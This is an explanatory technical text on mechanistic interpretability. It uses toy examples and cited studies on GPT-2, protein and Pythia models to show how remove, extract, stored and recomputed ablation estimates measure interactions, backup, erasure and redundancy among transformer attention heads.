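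Results can also disagree for whole circuits. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares how much of a behaviour a circuit restores under patching with how much disappears when the same circuit is zeroed. The two scores differ by 0.224 to 0.852 across all five cases. This difference partly reflects the choice of replacement values, because patching uses activations from another prompt while the ablation uses zeros, so it doesn't measure interaction alone.

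The AND and OR labels apply only when both heads push towards the right answer. If a head lowers the score by 2 when alone and by only 1 when the other heads are on, its gap is −1 − (−2) = +1. This is the same sign as an AND pair, but the head doesn't need the other heads to have its effect, and they partly counteract it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two heads that write against the correct name in GPT-2 small also have positive interactions. Interpreting the sign of a gap therefore also requires the signs of R and E.

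### Sorting the edges of a circuit

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the AND and OR cases into a procedure for real models. They work with edges instead of heads. An edge is the connection through which one component's output reaches another component's input, so cutting it blocks the write for that receiver only. Their procedure has three steps:

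1. Find a circuit by noising, keeping the edges whose corruption changes the output of the clean run.
2. Find a second circuit of about the same size by denoising.
3. Label the edges that appear only in the noising circuit AND, those that appear only in the denoising circuit OR, and those that appear in both ADDER.

To check the labels, they took pairs of edges with the same label and the same receiver in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task and cut one or both. They measured the change in the output using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The table gives the effect on the output relative to the state with both edges cut. The last row applies the gap formula to these figures.

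| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| first only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.44 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

These results match the three invented models closely, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because the labels come from single-edge tests at both extremes. For a pair of edges, the effect of cutting both equals the remove estimate for one plus the extract estimate for the other. An edge labelled AND has a large effect under noising and a small one under denoising, so cutting two of them should do about as much damage as cutting one. The check can still fail, because denoising takes place in a fully corrupted run, where the rest of the model is in a different state.

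Chen and colleagues also compared the edges with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to heads. AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles. An induction head, for example, receives input from both previous-token heads and heads that detect repeated names. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one of the heads that steer the name movers. The sorting procedure doesn't use these roles, so the match gives some independent support to the labels. This evidence comes from one task in one small model, and from one of the three search methods that Chen and colleagues tried.

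Combining the two tests also finds edges that noising alone misses. With one gradient-based search method and 5,000 edges, removing the circuit found by noising left the model 29% accurate on name completion, while removing an equally large circuit found by combining the tests left it 9% accurate. Denoising alone did nearly as well, at 13%, but its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour less well when run by themselves, because they omit AND edges.

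The number of AND, OR and ADDER edges found in a model such as GPT-2 depends on the search method as well as the model. A greedy search produced roughly equal numbers of the three types, while a method that learns which edges to keep produced far more ADDER edges. The relative sizes of the noising and denoising circuits also affect the counts. If the noising circuit is much larger, many ADDER edges appear only in that circuit and are mislabeled as AND.

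Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot identify XOR, where either input alone has an effect but the two together have none. Suppose two heads each score 4 alone and 0 together. Then R = −4 and E = 4, so both changes are large. Sorting heads only by whether each change is large would mislabel these two as ADDER. Computing the signed gap, which is −8 here, avoids this mistake.

### A zero gap does not prove independence

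An edge has one receiver, but a head can feed many. A head may need one partner and duplicate another, and its gap adds up the two effects. If they are equal and opposite, the gap is zero. The following scores for three heads give an example:

| Heads that write | F |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| c | 2 |
| a and b | 4 |
| a and c | 1 |
| b and c | 3 |
| a, b and c | 4 |

For head a, the remove estimate is 4 − 3 = 1 and the extract estimate is 1 − 0 = 1, so the gap is zero. But a's effect still depends on which other heads are on. It adds 3 to the score when only b is already on (4 − 1) and subtracts 1 when only c is on (1 − 2). The terms are I(ab) = 2, I(ac) = −2, I(bc) = 0 and I(abc) = 0. The two estimates agree because the terms that involve a and another head sum to zero (2 − 2 + 0).

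Measuring the other two gaps could be even more misleading. Head b has a gap of 3 − 1 = 2, and head c has a gap of 0 − 2 = −2. I(bc) is zero, and b and c each interact only with a, but someone looking at all three gaps might conclude that b and c interact with each other and that a works alone.

Every gap can be zero even when the heads interact. Suppose that any one of three heads scores 1, any two score 3 and all three score 4. Each head has R = 4 − 3 = 1 and E = 1, so its gap is zero. Each pair also has a zero gap, because it has the same gap as the head it leaves out. But a head adds 2 when exactly one other head is on, and only 1 otherwise. Every pair term is 1 and the triple term is −2, so the terms that a head shares with the others sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Proving that a head acts independently would require showing that it adds the same amount whichever other heads are on, not only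 when all or none of them are.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that noising L10H2 (head 2 in layer 10), one of the heads that can back up the name movers, lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after they switched off the name movers. They also report that L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.07 with the rest of the model, so restoring it in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by about 0.12. Without the test that switched off the name movers, these small values would suggest a minor head that acts more or less alone.

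Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel within one pair of heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore gives each pair separate scores for synergy and redundancy instead of one signed number. Among the ten heads it tests from the name-completion circuit, the strongest synergy is between an induction head and one of the heads that steer the name movers (0.383, against a redundancy of 0.003). Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

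Averaging over prompts can hide interactions in the same way. The gap between the average scores equals the mean of the per-prompt gaps, so a pair of heads that behaves like an AND on half the prompts and like an OR on the other half could have a mean gap of zero. Looking at the gap on each prompt would reveal this.

### Stored writes and the direct effect

The identity above assumes recomputed writes. With stored writes, each head's write is the same whichever other heads are on, so the estimates measure something simpler. This is clearest when the model has only attention layers and no rescaling, and the metric is linear in the logits, such as the logit difference. The score is then a constant from the embedding plus the direct contribution of each head's write at the last position. d_h(S) denotes this contribution for head h when the heads in S are on and recompute their writes, so d_h(N)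 is its value in the intact model.

Stored extraction therefore raises the score by exactly the sum of the intact contributions of the heads in A:

E_stored(A) = Σ d_h(N), over the heads h in A

This is the direct effect of A. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a component's direct effect as the change in the output from changing that component while holding all others constant. Stored removal subtracts the same sum from the intact score, so with stored writes the two estimates always agree in this kind of model.

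Recomputed removal also subtracts this sum, but it lets the other heads change:

R(A) = Σ d_h(N) over the heads in A + Σ [d_h(N) − d_h(N without A)] over the other heads

Subtracting the stored extract estimate from the removal estimate leaves the second sum, which is the total fall in the other heads' direct contributions when A is missing. A positive result means those heads were, on balance, relying on A, and a negative one means they compensated for its loss. *Successor Heads* (2023) calls this quantity the indirect effect and describes a way to measure it in a single run. The method replaces a head's output throughout the run, then restores the original at the very end, so that only the changes in other components remain.

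The recomputed gap contains a further part, because in a recomputed extraction the heads in A also lose their usual input:

D(A) = Σ [d_h(N) − d_h(N without A)] over the other heads + Σ [d_h(N) − d_h(A)] over the heads in A

The first sum is the contribution the other heads lose when A is off, and the second is the contribution A loses when the others are off. The two sums swap for A's complement, so A and its complement have equal gaps. In the induction example, both heads have a gap of 3.5. The previous-token head's gap comes entirely from the first sum, because the induction head's contribution falls from 4 to 0.5 when the previous-token head is off. The induction head's gap comes entirely from the second sum. Adding a stored extraction to the two recomputed estimates therefore lets us determine the direction of dependence, which we can't tell from the gap alone.

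In this kind of model, heads interact only by changing what other heads write. Two heads in the last layer cannot interact, even if both copy the same name to the output, because neither can read what the other writes and their contributions add.

In real models, the contributions don't add exactly because of the final rescaling, as *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out. Fixing the scale at its value in the intact run makes the logits a sum of contributions again. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses this method on DeepMind's large language model Chinchilla as it answers multiple-choice questions. The study used patching to measure the total effects of the 45 components with the largest direct effects, 32 heads and 13 MLPs. The total effects matched the direct ones only loosely, and the two components with the largest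 direct effects had much smaller total effects. Because MLPs also respond to a missing write, the difference between total and direct effects in such a model includes changes in the contributions of both MLPs and other heads.

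## When later heads depend on the write

When a later head uses an earlier head's write, the two heads produce part of the result together, and each way of measuring assigns that shared part differently. An extended version of the invented induction model shows how. It has three heads, no MLPs and no rescaling, and its prompt is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

- The previous-token head, p, writes "cat" into the stream at "sat". It adds nothing to the logit difference directly.
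- The induction head, i, adds 4 if p writes and 0.5 if p does not.
- A third head, c, copies "sat" without any help from the other two and always adds 1.

With all three heads on, the logit difference is 5. With none on, it is 0.

### Following a deleted write

Suppose we delete p's write at "sat". Before the deletion, the stream at that position is r + w, where w is p's write and r is everything else. The induction head scores "sat" by taking the dot product of its query q, computed at the final "cat", with the key it computes at "sat":

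score = q · W_K (r + w) = q · W_K r + q · W_K w

Deleting w removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Scores always split this way because, as Kamath and colleagues explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an attention score before the softmax is bilinear in the streams at the query and key positions, meaning that it is linear in either stream when the other is fixed. If p's write at the final position also affected q, deleting that write would remove further terms.

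The effect on the attention weights is less simple because of the softmax. Suppose that i gives "sat" an eighth of its attention when p is off, and that p's write adds 6.5 to the score for "sat". The odds for "sat" then rise from 1:7 to about 665:7, which is a weight of about 99%. If i adds 4 times its weight on "sat" to the logit difference, it contributes just under 4 with p's write and 0.5 without it. When p is off, the other positions receive most of i's attention even though their scores have not changed.

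A small change to p's write is a poor guide to this loss. Halving the write leaves 79% of i's attention on "sat" and causes a loss of about 0.8, compared with 3.5 for deleting it. The gradient in the intact model gives an even worse estimate of 0.27, because i already attends almost entirely to "sat" and weakening the write slightly barely changes that. A gradient-based screen can therefore rank a head like p far too low.

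The remove estimate for p is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and all of it comes from the change in i's write. In a deeper model, the estimate would also include changes in the heads that read i's write and in the heads that read those heads' writes.

### What extraction leaves out

Extracting p means switching off i and c. The previous-token head still writes "cat" at "sat", as in the intact model, because it depends only on the token embeddings. But the score stays at 0, because i is off and no other head uses the write.

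With the other heads off, a write can reach the logits only directly or through an MLP, and neither route moves information to another token position. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, so p's write at "sat" cannot reach the prediction.

The previous-token head also writes at the last position, where it records that the word before "cat" was "The". This is its only write that can affect the extract estimate, but i depends on a different one. Any head whose useful write is at an earlier position will likewise score close to zero when extracted alone, however important it is. Replacing the other heads' writes with averages instead of zeros does not help, because a fixed average does not respond to p.

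The induction head writes at the last position, so its write does reach the logits. As before, it adds 0.5 if recomputed and 4 if stored.

### Who gets credit for the shared work

The three estimates for each head are:

| | p | i | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, recomputed | 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Extract, recomputed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Extract, stored | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The intact total of 5 consists of 0.5 that i adds alone, 1 from c, and 3.5 that requires both p and i. Removing either p or i eliminates the 3.5, so the remove estimates count it twice and their sum is 3.5 too high. Extracting either one with a recomputed write restores none of the 3.5, so those estimates omit it and their sum is 3.5 too low. Stored extraction counts it once and assigns it all to i, the head whose write carries it to the output.

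Only the stored estimates add up to the intact total, but that doesn't make them the correct division of credit. They assign nothing to p, although the model would lose 70% of its logit difference without it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits the shared 3.5 equally between p and i. This gives 1.75 to p, 2.25 to i and 1 to c, which also adds up to 5. When heads interact only in pairs, as here, a head's Shapley value is the average of its recomputed remove and extract estimates. None of these divisions is more accurate than the others, because they measure different things about the same eight possible runs.

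The two estimates agree when we treat p and i as one unit. Removing both lowers the score from 5 to 1, and extracting both raises it from 0 to 4, so both estimates are 4. This is because the gap between the estimates leaves out interactions between heads within the set, and neither p nor i interacts with c.

The other two pairs still separate p from i, and each has a gap of 3.5. The remove and extract estimates are 4.5 and 1 for p and c, and 5 and 1.5 for i and c. In this small model, testing pairs therefore shows which two heads work together, and the order of the layers shows which one uses the other's write.

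### Two heads in a protein model

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested a similar pair of heads in ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that predicts missing amino acids in protein sequences. Cells normally start a protein with the amino acid methionine. When they masked the first position of 63 test sequences, methionine was the model's top prediction in 57.

The prediction depends heavily on L6H8 (head 8 in layer 6). This head attends to a marker that the model places before every sequence and writes a vector that favours methionine. Deleting the head made the prediction fail in about 65% of sequences. L6H8 attends to the marker only if its query has the right form, and L1H8 helps to build that query by writing at the masked position. L6H8 therefore depends on L1H8 through its query (Q-composition), whereas i depends on p through its keys.

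Jedryszek and Crook measured how often each of these arrangements restored the prediction:

| Arrangement | Methionine ranked first |
|---|---|
| L1H8 alone | 50% |
| L6H8 alone | 5% |
| Both outputs, added outside the network | 15% |
| Both heads working in sequence | 100% |
| Intact model | 100% |

The two heads do more in sequence than we would expect from their separate results. The interaction formula gives 100 − 50 − 5 = 45 percentage points, plus the rate with neither head on.

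This figure alone would be weak evidence that one head uses the other's write. A case counts as a success only if methionine scores higher than every other amino acid, so two contributions that are each too small could succeed together by adding up. The third arrangement tests this explanation by adding the two outputs without letting L1H8 affect L6H8's query. It restores the prediction in only 15% of cases.

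The comparison would be more convincing if the paper explained how it obtained the added outputs. The main text refers readers to the methods section, which does not describe this test. If L6H8's output came from a run without L1H8, its query would have been poor and the 15% would be expected. If it came from the intact run, it would already include L1H8's effect, and the low rate would need another explanation. Oddly, adding L6H8's output to L1H8's also does worse than L1H8 alone. This may be because L1H8's output normally passes through later layers, which the addition bypasses.

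The single-head results are not pure extractions either, because up to this point in the paper the ablations affected only the masked position. The rest of the network still processed the marker normally, so L6H8 alone still had an intact marker to read. Unlike p in the invented model, L1H8 writes at the position where the model makes its prediction, so its write can reach the output without another head.

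Other experiments in the paper give more direct evidence that the information L6H8 needs to act at the first position reaches it through its query. Jedryszek and Crook took runs with the mask inside the sequence, where the model does not predict methionine, and replaced L6H8's query with the one from a run with the mask at the start. The model then predicted methionine in 93% of cases. A query in this model combines what earlier layers have written with a rotation that encodes the position. Replacing only the written content produced methionine in 34% of cases, and replacing only the rotation did so in 1%. Replacing the stream at the marker had almost no effect.

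The same study shows how much an extraction can depend on the MLPs. When the researchers switched off everything at every position except the attention layers that contain the two heads, the model never predicted methionine. When they restored three early MLPs at the marker and kept the two attention layers on only at the masked position, the model predicted methionine 80.4% of the time. The MLPs build the representation of the marker that L6H8 reads. Without them, L6H8 fails even though L1H8 is on, so a low score for the pair would be poor evidence against a dependence between the heads.

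Extraction also removes components that normally compete with the extracted ones. When only a minimal circuit was left on, it predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside the sequence, compared with 0% for the full model. The extracted components could correctly predict methionine at the first position, but they relied on the rest of the model to avoid predicting it elsewhere.

### Patterns or values

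Removing a write shows how much the model loses without it, but not how later heads were using it. In 2024, Singh and colleagues distinguished between the possible uses in the small two-layer model introduced earlier. This is an early result from a toy model, but its controls are unusually complete.

The task uses images of handwritten characters from 50 classes. Each prompt contains two images, each with its label, and then a new image from one of the two classes. There are five possible labels, and the experimenters reassign them at random in every prompt, so the model has to find the right label in the prompt. Choosing at random between the two labels shown would give 50% accuracy, and choosing among all five would give 20%. Each layer of the model has eight heads. In the first layer, heads 1, 2 and 5 attend mainly to the previous token. The induction heads are in the second layer.

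Singh and colleagues deleted groups of first-layer heads while holding part of the second layer fixed. In one version, they froze the second layer's attention patterns, so that a deletion could affect only what its heads copied. In the other, they froze its values, so that a deletion could affect only where its heads attended. All the second-layer heads stayed on. The table gives the model's accuracy:

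| First-layer heads that write | Patterns frozen | Values frozen |
|---|---|---|
| all eight | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| all except the previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| only the previous-token heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| none | 55% | 11% |

Deleting the previous-token heads hardly matters if the second layer still attends to the right places, but it causes a drop of 30 percentage points if the second layer's attention patterns are computed without them. These heads therefore contribute almost entirely through the second layer's attention patterns. In the invented model, p behaves the same way. Removing it causes no drop if we freeze i's attention pattern, and a drop of 3.5 if we freeze i's values.

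The result is reversed for the other five first-layer heads. Deleting them lowers performance by less than 1 point when the values are frozen and by about 66 points when the patterns are frozen. These heads change what the induction heads copy, an effect called V-composition. Singh and colleagues note that this differs from the usual account of induction, in which the first layer matters mainly for finding the right position. A researcher who looked only for previous-token heads would miss these five, which make up more than half of the first layer and which the model needs to do the task reliably.

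Neither group has much direct effect on the output. As described earlier, deleting the whole first layer worsens the result by only 0.01 points when both the patterns and the values are frozen. The losses in the table therefore come from changes in the second layer.

The bottom two rows also allow an extract estimate, with the first-layer heads as N and the second layer always on. For the previous-token heads, the estimates in percentage points are:

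| | Patterns frozen | Values frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Remove estimate | 0.14 | 30 |
| Extract estimate | −21 | 88 |
| Gap | 21 | −58 |

With the values frozen, the previous-token heads raise accuracy from 11% to 99.32% when they are the only first-layer heads that write. Removing them from the full set lowers accuracy by much less, because the remaining five heads still support attention patterns good enough for 69.87% accuracy. Some of this gap may arise because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

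With the patterns frozen, the extract estimate is negative because accuracy falls from 55% with no first-layer heads to 34.27% with only the previous-token heads. The writes from these heads therefore make the copied values worse. The other five heads normally prevent this damage or outweigh it, which is why the remove estimate is close to zero. Singh and colleagues saw similar interference when they kept only one second-layer head on at a time, and deleting the previous-token heads improved accuracy in some of those tests.

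They also tested single pairs, with one head on in each layer and the second layer's values frozen. Head 2 in the first layer and head 3 in the second reached 90% accuracy, which makes them the closest match to p and i. But head 2 could also support two other induction heads, and head 3 could also use the writes of the other two previous-token heads. In a model wired like this, a single pair will usually still have a gap, because each head also works with heads outside the pair.

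### Previous-token heads in billion-parameter models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests in much larger models whether induction depends on previous-token heads. Each 256-token prompt contains a random token A followed by a random token B, surrounded by filler, and ends with A again. The model should then predict B. The study selects previous-token heads whose attention to the preceding position is at least 100 times what evenly spread attention would give, and deletes them as a group. A separate experiment deletes a group of induction heads.

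The models are Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token. The table gives the share of 2,000 prompts on which each model ranked B first:

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads deleted | Induction heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0% (8 heads) | 0.25% (3 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0% (9 heads) | 0.05% (3 heads) |
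| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.30% (8 heads) | 0% (4 heads) |

Deleting either group eliminates nearly all of the correct answers, as expected if the induction heads need what the previous-token heads write. Adding the two remove estimates counts the shared work twice, as it does for p and i. In Pythia 1B, the two groups have no heads in common, and their remove estimates are 4.05 and 3.80 percentage points, which add up to almost double the accuracy the model had to lose.

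The evidence is limited because the intact models rarely succeed. The results rest on 81 correct answers in Pythia 1B, 20 in OLMo 1B and 96 in OLMoE. With scores this low, even moderate damage to a model could reduce them to zero.

The random controls are also less informative than they look. Deleting randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 4.40% in Pythia 1B, 2.20% in OLMo 1B and 1.30% in OLMoE. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports the same three figures as controls for the induction heads, although that experiment deleted fewer heads, from partly different layers. The controls therefore don't appear to match the previous-token groups in size and layer. In OLMoE, deleting random heads also removed almost three quarters of the correct answers.

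The effect of deleting one random draw of heads is a poor guide to what deleting other heads would do. In another of the study's experiments, Pythia 1B's accuracy after deletion varied from 0.65% to 28.30% across eight random draws, compared with 36.05% for the original draw. The eight draws averaged 8.02%, about twice the intact model's accuracy, and the study could not find a consistent reason why deleting heads would help.

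Even with better controls, these deletions could not show how the dependence works. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* attributes the loss to the keys that previous-token heads build for induction heads. This is the most likely explanation, given what researchers know about induction. But all later components recomputed their outputs after the deletion, so the same loss could come from changes in values or from damage to the MLPs. Freezing the attention patterns, as Singh and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

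Other large-model evidence suggests that a few induction heads are often less essential than the table implies. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the writes of the five strongest induction heads in each of several models with their averages. This destroyed between 3.6% (GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the models' in-context gain, which is an improvement in loss. The second-smallest effect was in GPT-2-medium (4.7%). These results don't necessarily conflict with the accuracy test above, because loss responds to gradual changes in probability, while the accuracy test counts only prompts on which the right token comes first. But they mean that a near-total drop in accuracy on one induction test is not evidence of a near-total loss of in-context learning.

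The same study also removed a much larger group of heads, which it calls a community, and then the community without its five strongest induction heads. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of removing them and of removing the rest of the community added up to well over the effect of removing the whole community. The separate removals again counted the heads' shared contribution more than once. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing it destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while removing an equal number of heads outside it destroyed 2.9%.

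### Later heads that erase an earlier write

A later head can also cancel an earlier write. Suppose the invented model has a fourth head, e, in a later layer than c. Head e reads c's write and adds −0.9 times that write to the stream. The intact score is then 4.1 instead of 5.

Removing c now lowers the score by only 0.1, because e stops writing when it has nothing to cancel. Extracting c raises the score by 1, whether its write is stored or recomputed, because e is off. The direct effect of c is also 1, ten times the drop from removing it. For e, the remove estimate is −0.9 and the recomputed extract estimate is 0, since e does nothing without c's write. Both heads have a gap of −0.9.

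Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads that behave like e in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They were following up a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that some components might clear old information from the residual stream to make room for new information. To track how much of a write survives, they used the projection ratio:

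projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the write and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the stream contains the full write, and a ratio of 0 means it contains nothing in the write's direction.

For L0H2, a head in the model's first layer (layer 0), the median ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 had written. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they cancelled about 90.7% of its write. These figures come from 300 random samples of the model's training data.

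The six heads might have been writing in that direction regardless of what L0H2 did. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's write only from the stream that the six heads used to compute their values. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on these heads reading the write. This dependence is V-composition, like the contribution of the five other first-layer heads in the model of Singh and colleagues, but here it removes information. The ratio fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components also contribute to the erasure.

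The usual way of measuring a head's direct effect multiplies its write by the unembedding vectors, which assumes that the write reaches the end of the model unchanged. Erasure makes this measurement misleading. Janiak and colleagues measured L0H2's direct contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, and the part of the six erasing heads' direct contribution that depended on L0H2. The two contributions tended to have opposite signs (r = −0.702). The fitted slope was −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to contribute.

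One of their examples is the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". L0H2's direct effect suggests that it helps raise "bottom" above "top". But when the researchers gave L0H2 input from unrelated texts, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so the head was not using the sentence to choose between the two words. The same change strongly affected four other heads with large direct effects on this kind of prompt.

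Using a mean reference value should avoid much of this error. If a head's write favours "bottom" by about the same amount in every text, replacing the write with its average barely changes that preference, so the measured direct effect is small. Replacing it with zero removes the whole preference and makes the direct effect look large. A remove estimate with recomputed writes is safer in either case, because it includes the erasing heads' response.

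The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. It also doesn't show that L0H2 is unimportant, because other components can use a write before later heads erase it. Janiak and colleagues include this use in their definition of erasure. Extracting L0H2 with all other heads off would miss any use other heads make of its write, and would count the part that later heads normally erase.

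We also cannot tell an erasing head from a backup head by the size and sign of the gap. Suppose we replace e with a head b that adds 0.9 only when c is missing. Removing c again causes a drop of 0.1, extracting it again gives 1, and the gap is again −0.9. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at what the later head writes in each run. When c is removed, e stops writing, whereas b starts.

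## When other heads can do the same job

The remove estimate measures what the model loses without a head, so it is small whenever other heads can supply the same effect. Sometimes several heads were already supplying it, and sometimes a backup head supplies it only once the usual head is missing. Deleting heads one at a time gives similar numbers in both cases, but the stored and recomputed versions of the estimates distinguish them.

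### Backup heads and heads that are always active

Suppose a model has two heads, no MLPs and no final rescaling, and its logit difference is 0 with both heads off. Head a adds 4. Head b is in a later layer and reads a's output. It adds nothing when a is on and 3 when a is off. The logit difference is therefore 4 with both heads on, 4 with only a on, and 3 with only b on.

Removing a reduces the total by only 1, although a supplies the whole 4 in the intact model. Removing b changes nothing. As in the earlier OR model, removing the heads one at a time misses most of the effect. The order of removal also matters, because removing a reduces the total by 4 once b is gone.

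Now consider two heads that are active together. Take the induction model from the previous section and add a second previous-token head identical to p. With one such head, the induction head gives "sat" about 99% of its attention. With both, it gives "sat" more than 99.99%, so either head adds very little to the other. Let N contain only the two previous-token heads, which means that the induction head stays on throughout and recomputes its write. The table compares the estimates:

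| | a | b | Each previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, recomputed | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Remove, stored | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Extract, recomputed | 4 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Extract, stored | 4 | 0 | 3.46 |

From the top row alone, b and the previous-token heads all look unimportant. Storing the writes makes no difference to the previous-token heads, because each writes the same vector whether or not the other is on. But b's write from the intact run contributes nothing, so extracting b gives 0 with the stored write and 3 when b recomputes. Likewise, removing head a causes a loss of 4 if b keeps its stored write but only 1 if b recomputes, so b must have made up the other 3.

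An erasing head can also score higher when it recomputes its write than when its stored write is used. Head e in the previous section has a stored extract estimate of −0.9 and a recomputed one of 0. The stored estimate distinguishes backup heads from erasing heads because it is about zero for a backup head and negative for an erasing head.

Recomputed extraction can miss a backup head that needs input from other heads. If b needed an earlier head's output to find the right name, it would score close to zero with everything else off. A safer test is to delete only a and measure b's direct contribution before and after. In this example, it rises from 0 to 3.

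### Redundant heads in the same layer

Evidence that single heads are often dispensable goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), a study of BERT and an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer. The study scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact translation model scored 36.05.

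Deleting the 96 heads that the translation model uses to read the source sentence, one at a time, changed the score significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose. The largest fall was 0.53 points. Keeping only the best head in a single layer, with all other layers intact, changed the score by less than 0.4 points in 15 of the model's 18 attention layers. In the last of the layers that connect the translation to the source sentence, it lowered the score by 13.56 points. The same test on BERT lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point in any layer.

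Choosing the best head and measuring its performance on the same sentences inflates the result. When Michel and colleagues chose the heads on separate data, keeping only one head in a layer made no significant difference for any layer of BERT, but this was true of only half of the translation model's layers.

These results are not extract estimates because they don't include the score with the whole layer turned off. If a layer does little for the task, keeping any one of its heads will appear to be enough. Later layers may also have compensated for the missing heads.

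Removing heads from all the layers at once can harm a model even when each layer has redundant heads. Michel and colleagues could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Ranking the heads by the effects of single deletions also gave worse results than ranking them by a gradient-based score. A single deletion measures a head's importance while every other head is in place, which can be a poor guide to its importance once many of them are gone.

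Singh and colleagues' two-layer image-labelling model, described earlier, is a cleaner case. It has no MLPs and no layers after the second, so no later component can compensate for a missing second-layer head. The eight heads in that layer cannot act as backups for one another either, because none of them receives another's output as input. Any redundancy among them must come from heads that are active at the same time.

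Deleting any one of the eight heads barely changed accuracy, except for Head 3, the strongest. Deleting Head 3 lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points (the paper reports a loss of 1% in one place and a remaining accuracy of around 98% in another). Yet Head 3 alone also reached 98%, with errors on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. Head 2 alone reached 75%, although deleting it made almost no difference.

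The first layer stayed on in all these runs, and the paper does not give the accuracy with the whole second layer off. If that accuracy lies between the two guessing rates of 20% and 50%, the extract estimate for Head 3 within the second layer is between 48 and 78 points. The remove estimate is at most about 2 points.

### How the heads can be additive

Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the heads additive. Their effects on accuracy are far from additive, since two groups of heads that each reach 98% alone reach 99.99% together. Their effects on the logits could still be additive. Accuracy depends only on whether the right label's logit is higher than the wrong label's, so raising it further once it is higher doesn't change accuracy.

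An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose Head 3 adds 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, and the other seven heads together add another 2. Each prompt also has an offset of its own, which favours the right label in some prompts and the wrong one in others. If the offsets follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the results are:

| Second-layer heads that write | Mean logit difference | Accuracy |
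|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| only Head 3 | 2 | 98% |
| all except Head 3 | 2 | 98% |
| all eight | 4 | over 99.99% |

Measured in logits, the remove and extract estimates for Head 3 are both 2, so the gap is zero. Measured in accuracy, the remove estimate is about 2 percentage points and the extract estimate is about 48. The same heads are therefore additive in logits but highly redundant in accuracy.

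This is an inference, since the paper does not report the four logit differences needed to test it. It does report that the loss falls steadily as heads are switched on from strongest to weakest, even when Head 3 stays off. That is consistent with additive logits, but also with diminishing returns from each added head.

Singh and colleagues checked whether the other heads did especially well on the 1,553 sequences that Head 3 got wrong. The other heads mostly did worse there than on the whole set, which suggests that some sequences are hard for every head. The intact model still answers nearly all of the 1,553 correctly. We would expect this if each head gives the right label some support, but too little to win on the hard sequences by itself.

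The task did not require this redundancy. Singh and colleagues trained the model from scratch with only one of its eight second-layer heads, and any of the eight could learn the task almost perfectly. Training was slower than with all eight, so the extra heads may exist because they speed up learning.

### Backup name movers and the completeness test

Wang and colleagues found the best-known backup heads in their name-completion circuit. After they knocked out the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over part of the copying.

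A circuit can reproduce the full model's score without including its backup heads. In the invented model, a circuit that contains only a scores 4, exactly like the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. The completeness test can reveal what is missing. It deletes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the two scores. For a circuit C and a set K of heads within it,

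incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(N without K)|

A complete circuit should give a small value for every choice of K. With K = {a}, the circuit that contains only a scores 0 and the full model scores 3, so the incompleteness is 3. Adding b to the circuit reduces the incompleteness to 0. If K is empty, the formula measures faithfulness. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million sets K, so in practice one can test only some of them. These tests may miss a backup head if no tested set includes the heads it replaces.

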